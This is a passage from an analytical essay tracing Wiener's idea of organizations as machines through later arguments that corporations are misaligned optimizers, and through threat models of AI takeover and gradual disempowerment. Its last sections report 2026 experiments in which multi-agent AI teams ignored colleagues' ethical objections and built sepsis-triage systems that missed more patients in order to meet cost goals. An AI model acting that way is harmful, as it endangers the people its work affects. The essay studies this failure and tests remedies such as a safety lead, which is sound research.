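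Wiener's demand that organizations treat people as responsible human beings could in principle correct both faults, since a responsible person questions aims as well as methods. But in the chapter he did not say who should have authority to change an aim. The clerks may also be content with the wrong aim, especially if they receive the bonus.

### Handing over responsibility

*God and Golem, Inc.* examines in more detail why anyone would want an organization of cogs. Wiener described what he called the gadget worshiper, an engineer or organizer of engineering who is impatient with human unpredictability. He knew this type best from free enterprise but thought it existed under communism too. The gadget worshiper picks meek subordinates who work hard and show little initiative. He is delighted to learn that a machine can do some of their work, because it is efficient, obedient and "never talking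 back."

Wiener also suspected that people want to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions, though he admitted that this motive was harder to establish in any concrete case. They place the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot question, or on a device that they don't fully understand but take to be objective. His examples included castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first and firing squads in which some members receive blank cartridges. He expected the official who pushes the button in the last atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

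Wiener's example of hiding behind superiors was Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps and who pleaded at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had followed orders. Wiener mentioned him in one sentence and did not examine the trial. The example raises a problem for the 1954 passage, because if a person used as a part really is a part, an official can escape blame by pleading that he was only a cog. Wiener plainly rejected that excuse. The best way to reconcile the two books is to read the earlier passage as describing what an organization does with people, who can still refuse and so remain answerable. The 1954 chapter supports this reading, since Wiener wrote there that a person with a proper sense of tragedy would not hand a choice between good and evil to a machine without continuing to accept full responsibility for it.

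Some experimental evidence now supports his suspicion about devices. In another of their studies, Köbis and colleagues had 597 people either report die rolls themselves or delegate the reports to a machine. About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 percent among those who had to give the machine an explicit rule for each roll, and to about half among those who trained it by choosing a set of examples. Only about 15 percent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. People apparently found it easier to cheat when they didn't have to spell it out, although some may also have taken a dial marked "profit" as permission to cheat.

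When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, the researchers found no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from people. That fits Wiener's view that people can shift blame onto a human being as well as onto a device. But these participants were passing responsibility down to an agent, and the experiments did not test whether people also pass it to their superiors, as Eichmann did.

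The closest the 1964 book comes to a remedy is keeping a person in the process. People usually pursue a wish in stages and compare each result with what they expected. "The feedback goes through us," Wiener wrote, so we can turn back before it is too late. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. For machine translation, he proposed an office in which an expert linguist judges the machine's alternatives sentence by sentence, rather than approving a finished text. The linguist is a safeguard only if the office lets her reject a translation her superiors are waiting for.

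## Corporations as misaligned optimizers: later uses of the argument, 2015 to 2026

The American computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis ties Wiener's machines of flesh and blood directly to present worries about AI, though he first compared organizations to AI without mentioning Wiener. In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In his reply, *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) wrote that people had long been building "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions", namely governments, corporations and NGOs. He argued that people design these to serve the common good, but imperfectly, and that the organizations develop goals of their own. He thought no intelligent chief executive believes that the company efficiently benefits its shareholders. But he added that organizations still serve us, and that without them the world couldn't feed its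 seven billion people. He expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so."

### Hillis's hybrid superintelligences

Hillis opened *The First Machine Intelligences*, his chapter in *Possible Minds* (2019), with Wiener's "flesh and blood" passage. He credited Wiener with recognizing that corporations and bureaus were the first intelligent machines. Hillis called them hybrid superintelligences, networks of people and information technology that can know more and make more complex plans than any individual. In Wiener's time the technology was telephones, telegraphs and tabulating machines, and now it is databases and computer networks.

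This credits Wiener with more than he wrote. He called such organizations machines but not intelligences, and in 1948 he had called the state stupider than most of its components. He worried mainly about people who would use a machine, or a machine-like method, to control everyone else, while Hillis worries about what the organization itself pursues. Hillis insisted that talk of "what General Motors is trying to do" is not a metaphor, whereas Wiener used the djinnee as a figure of speech for "a whole corporation." The djinnee still partly supports Hillis, because it has a purpose that the man who opens the jar didn't choose.

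Hillis counted an organization's goals as true goals because they direct its actions. A thermostat's setting is a goal by the same standard, so the claim is less mysterious than it sounds.

He gave a fuller version of the argument in a talk, *Emergences* (Hillis, 2019). Facebook's business model led it to help conspiracy theorists find one another, he said, although nobody at the company decided to do so. Large companies can also track the details of bills in Congress in a way no individual can, so they have more success influencing governments. The resources they gather pay for better technology, which helps them gather more.

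Hillis argued that no individual can control such an organization, and based this on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. In Hillis's version, a controller needs "as many states as the thing you're controlling." Ashby's law describes a regulator trying to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose twelve things can go wrong in a factory, and the same response to two troubles never gives the same result. A manager with three responses can reduce the possible outcomes to four at best, because 12 ÷ 3 = 4. To get the same outcome every time, she needs twelve responses. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes, a variety of at least log₂ *D* − log₂ *R* in Wiener's units of information.

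The law is sound, but Hillis drew too much from it. It limits control over every detail, and people often care about much less. An inspector who only wants to stop a factory from poisoning a river can manage with two orders, "carry on" and "close", however complicated the factory is. Owners can also widen their range of responses by hiring managers, although they then have to control the managers. One person can't steer everything a large company does, but Hillis made the stronger claim that such systems are "by definition" beyond individual control.

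Hillis was closer to Wiener when he discussed employees. He said they could once decide not to apply a company policy that made no sense or was unkind, but that this gets harder as more of the policy goes into software, until the staff "literally can't solve your problem even if they want to." In the case-closing office, clerks could refuse to rush, but if the software closes every case after an hour, their objections no longer help the applicant.

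In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik questioned whether such organizations frustrate human goals. She accepted that industrialization had produced something like superhuman agents, but she noted that over the same period people on average became healthier and had fewer accidents. She saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to be misaligned with ours. Hillis answered that it was "a matter of power balance." He said people can still influence corporations, but technology has done more to help large corporations coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them.

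Gopnik's averages don't show what caused the improvement. Labor unions and factory laws, which restrained companies, spread in the same period. Hillis offered no measure of the balance of power. The record Gopnik cited is some evidence that people can live well alongside very powerful organizations, at least while those organizations depend on people.

### Other routes to the comparison

In December 2017 two science fiction writers reached a similar view by thinking about technology billionaires' fear of AI. Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) argues that these men expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies. Salon (2017) quoted his line that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image." Charles Stross made a similar case in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), a keynote to a hackers' congress in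 Leipzig. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) summarizes Stross's view that corporations are "slow AIs", built to optimize one kind of growth above any moral consideration.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argued in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that companies under orders to increase shareholder value are already paperclip maximizers, and cited drug companies that peddled opioids. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. O'Reilly credited Bostrom and Stross but did not mention Wiener. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain the company, but they hold stock options, so "we have given the humans the same reward function as the machine." Wiener had relied on people in that position to turn back before it was too late, but the executives O'Reilly described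 earn more if they carry on.

O'Reilly thought that people had given companies the wrong goal and could give them better ones, treating profit like gas in a car, necessary for the trip but not its purpose. In Wiener's terms, his corporation is a monkey's paw. Hillis's is a djinnee, because he thinks organizations develop goals of their own. If he is right, a better goal in the charter won't be enough, and people will also need the power to resist what the organization becomes.

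Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, started from a seventeenth-century image of the state as a giant artificial man. He called the rise of modern states and corporations the "First Singularity", a transformation that more than doubled life expectancy but also brought global wars and colonial exploitation. He argued that these organizations are like machines because people can copy them from place to place and they work regardless of who staffs them. He fears that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate and leave people out.

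The economist Glen Weyl sounded much more like Wiener in a talk in November 2025, though he drew on James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats the living world as one self-regulating system. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Weyl said that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences, and that digital systems become dangerous when their makers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback they need "to maintain homeostasis." His example of a good organization was the Japanese factory system Kaizen, in which workers learned enough about the whole production process to improve their own part of it. Wiener had complained of laboratory heads who kept their staff from gaining this kind of wider knowledge.

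### What a company of people cannot do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent proponent of the view that AI could destroy humanity, thinks corporations are a poor guide to that danger. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he compared them with a superintelligence one ability at a time. How well a company performs depends largely on whether people can divide up the task. Boeing's engineers together can design a far better airliner than any one of them could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that tried to win at Go in 2010 would still have lost to the world champion, because thousands of colleagues could hardly have improved the moves of its strongest player. Yudkowsky thought corporate strategy was more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are therefore usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee."

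A company also can't think faster than its people, and it rarely improves its basic ways of thinking. Its members don't all pursue the same goals. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal liability, and if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would take the greatest risk without receiving all the gain. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a tobacco company consists of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. A company also has to deal with governments, competitors and a public who are at least as clever as its own staff. A superintelligent program, by contrast, might copy itself, rewrite its own algorithms and act before anyone could respond.

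Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrated the limit with a simple model. If the quality of one person's ideas varies around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a team always picks its best idea, the average best idea is about 131 with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand. Miles gave lower figures, roughly 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but the gains shrink in the same way. The model overstates the benefit of adding people, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers have to recognize the best one. Miles added that a company can do a huge amount of work in a month but can't react faster than the people in it, which is part of why governments can keep up.

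AISafety.info similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity. A reader of the site replied that sufficiently clever organization might achieve more than this suggests, but companies haven't yet shown that it can.

These limits apply to a company in which only people do the thinking, and Miles left AI out of his comparison to keep it simple. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a company that wanted to win at Go no longer had to rely on its best human player. Hillis's hybrids always included technology, and the more decisions software makes, the less Yudkowsky's and Miles's limits apply. Their objections are strong against the claim that corporations have always been superintelligent, but much weaker against fears about corporations run largely by AI.

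Another objection is that corporations don't maximize any single goal. Hillis himself called organizations' goals "often self-contradictory", and management researchers take conflicting aims for granted. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, for example, uses computer simulations to study how complex organizations handle several performance goals at once. "Misaligned optimizer" is therefore a loose description of a whole company, but a company can do harm even if its goals are inconsistent. Even if the staff of the case-closing office sincerely held a dozen aims, a bonus tied to one proxy measure would be enough to make the office's decisions worse.

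### Alarm and reassurance

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same comparison. Hillis used it to raise an alarm. He said people should design laws of robotics for corporations, which "ought to be an easier job," instead of worrying about how to design them for imaginary machines. If they can't manage the easier job, success at the harder one looks unlikely. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, another of Edge's 2015 answers, cheerfully predicted that a world of superintelligent, machine-run corporations "won't be that different for humans than it is now", except with cheaper goods and more leisure.

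In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, also a chapter of *Possible Minds*, Steven Pinker argued that Wiener's dread of runaway technology conflicts with his defense of an open society. In Pinker's view, a society with working feedback can adapt its laws and norms to control its machines. He noted that Europeans burned heretics when they still wrote with quill pens, while the countries with the most advanced technology now score highest on democracy and human rights. This is decent evidence that technology alone doesn't produce tyranny, but it is weaker as an answer to Wiener, who thought the powerful could break the feedback by owning the means of communication.

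The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted that companies resemble the AI systems people fear. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), he wrote that Facebook consists entirely of people who know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected to Chiang using the resemblance to dismiss the danger of AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, which is no reason to think nobody will ever build such a plant. Several of his readers replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, which seems fair, though Chiang did call the feared AI a "boogeyman".

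Yudkowsky rejected both conclusions. He argued that people's survival alongside corporations doesn't show that they would survive a superintelligence, and that the harm corporations do doesn't make them "the real danger" unless someone has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

### Institutions that need people less

The reassuring argument depends on corporations and states continuing to need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need could disappear without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile machine. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose that influence. The effects can also spread, since companies that grow rich from AI can press governments for rules that favor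 more of it.

If this is right, Yudkowsky's example of the tobacco company is less reassuring. Its people might refuse a monstrous order, but a company with few employees has few people who could refuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one version of the process, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from ensuring those needs are met. An income from the state would keep people fed but wouldn't restore their ability to strike.

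Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind are too deterministic. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that would slow the process, so in their scenario society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition." People interpret what is happening to them and organize. They may also act on expectations, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička thinks the anticipation of powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

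He is right that resistance is likely, but he doesn't show that it would succeed. Workers can stop a company by striking while it still needs them, but they may not be able to stop it by protesting after it has replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for regulation and international coordination, so they don't regard the outcome as fixed.

### Organizations made of AI agents

Researchers can now build an organization entirely out of AI agents (language models with assigned roles and tools) and compare it with a single agent that runs on the same model, so that any difference comes from how the work is organized. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on twelve tasks. In ten, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal, in scenarios based on conduct that American federal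 agencies had punished, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, an AI software team had to build either a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because single agents sometimes refused the job, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organizations also preferred the single agents' work, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

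Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Managers had divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, never considered the ethics of the whole task. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but other agents ignored the concerns and then left them out of later messages. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Two OpenAI models, one of which had trouble following the email format, showed no consistent gap, so the effect doesn't hold for all AI organizations.

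A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. In the sepsis task, the system had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the system had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

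The teams' systems generally missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's, and better models did not reliably help. The table shows how many percentage points each team's safety score fell below the single agent's. The score was the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the other.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
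| Mythos Preview (most capable) | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents had an advantage of about 24 percentage points, which fell to about 4 when the researchers controlled for these behaviors. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because another Claude model labeled the behaviors and knew how each run had ended. The same explanation worked much less well in the news task.

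Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

Neither experiment shows an organization developing its own goals, as Hillis believes corporations do. The researchers supplied the business goals, and the teams sacrificed more to reach them. The results better fit Wiener's complaint about divided work, although he was defending people, and a narrow task does not degrade a program. The results also bear on his hope that a responsible member could correct an organization. Agents that objected by email changed little, while a safety lead with authority over every file usually made a difference.
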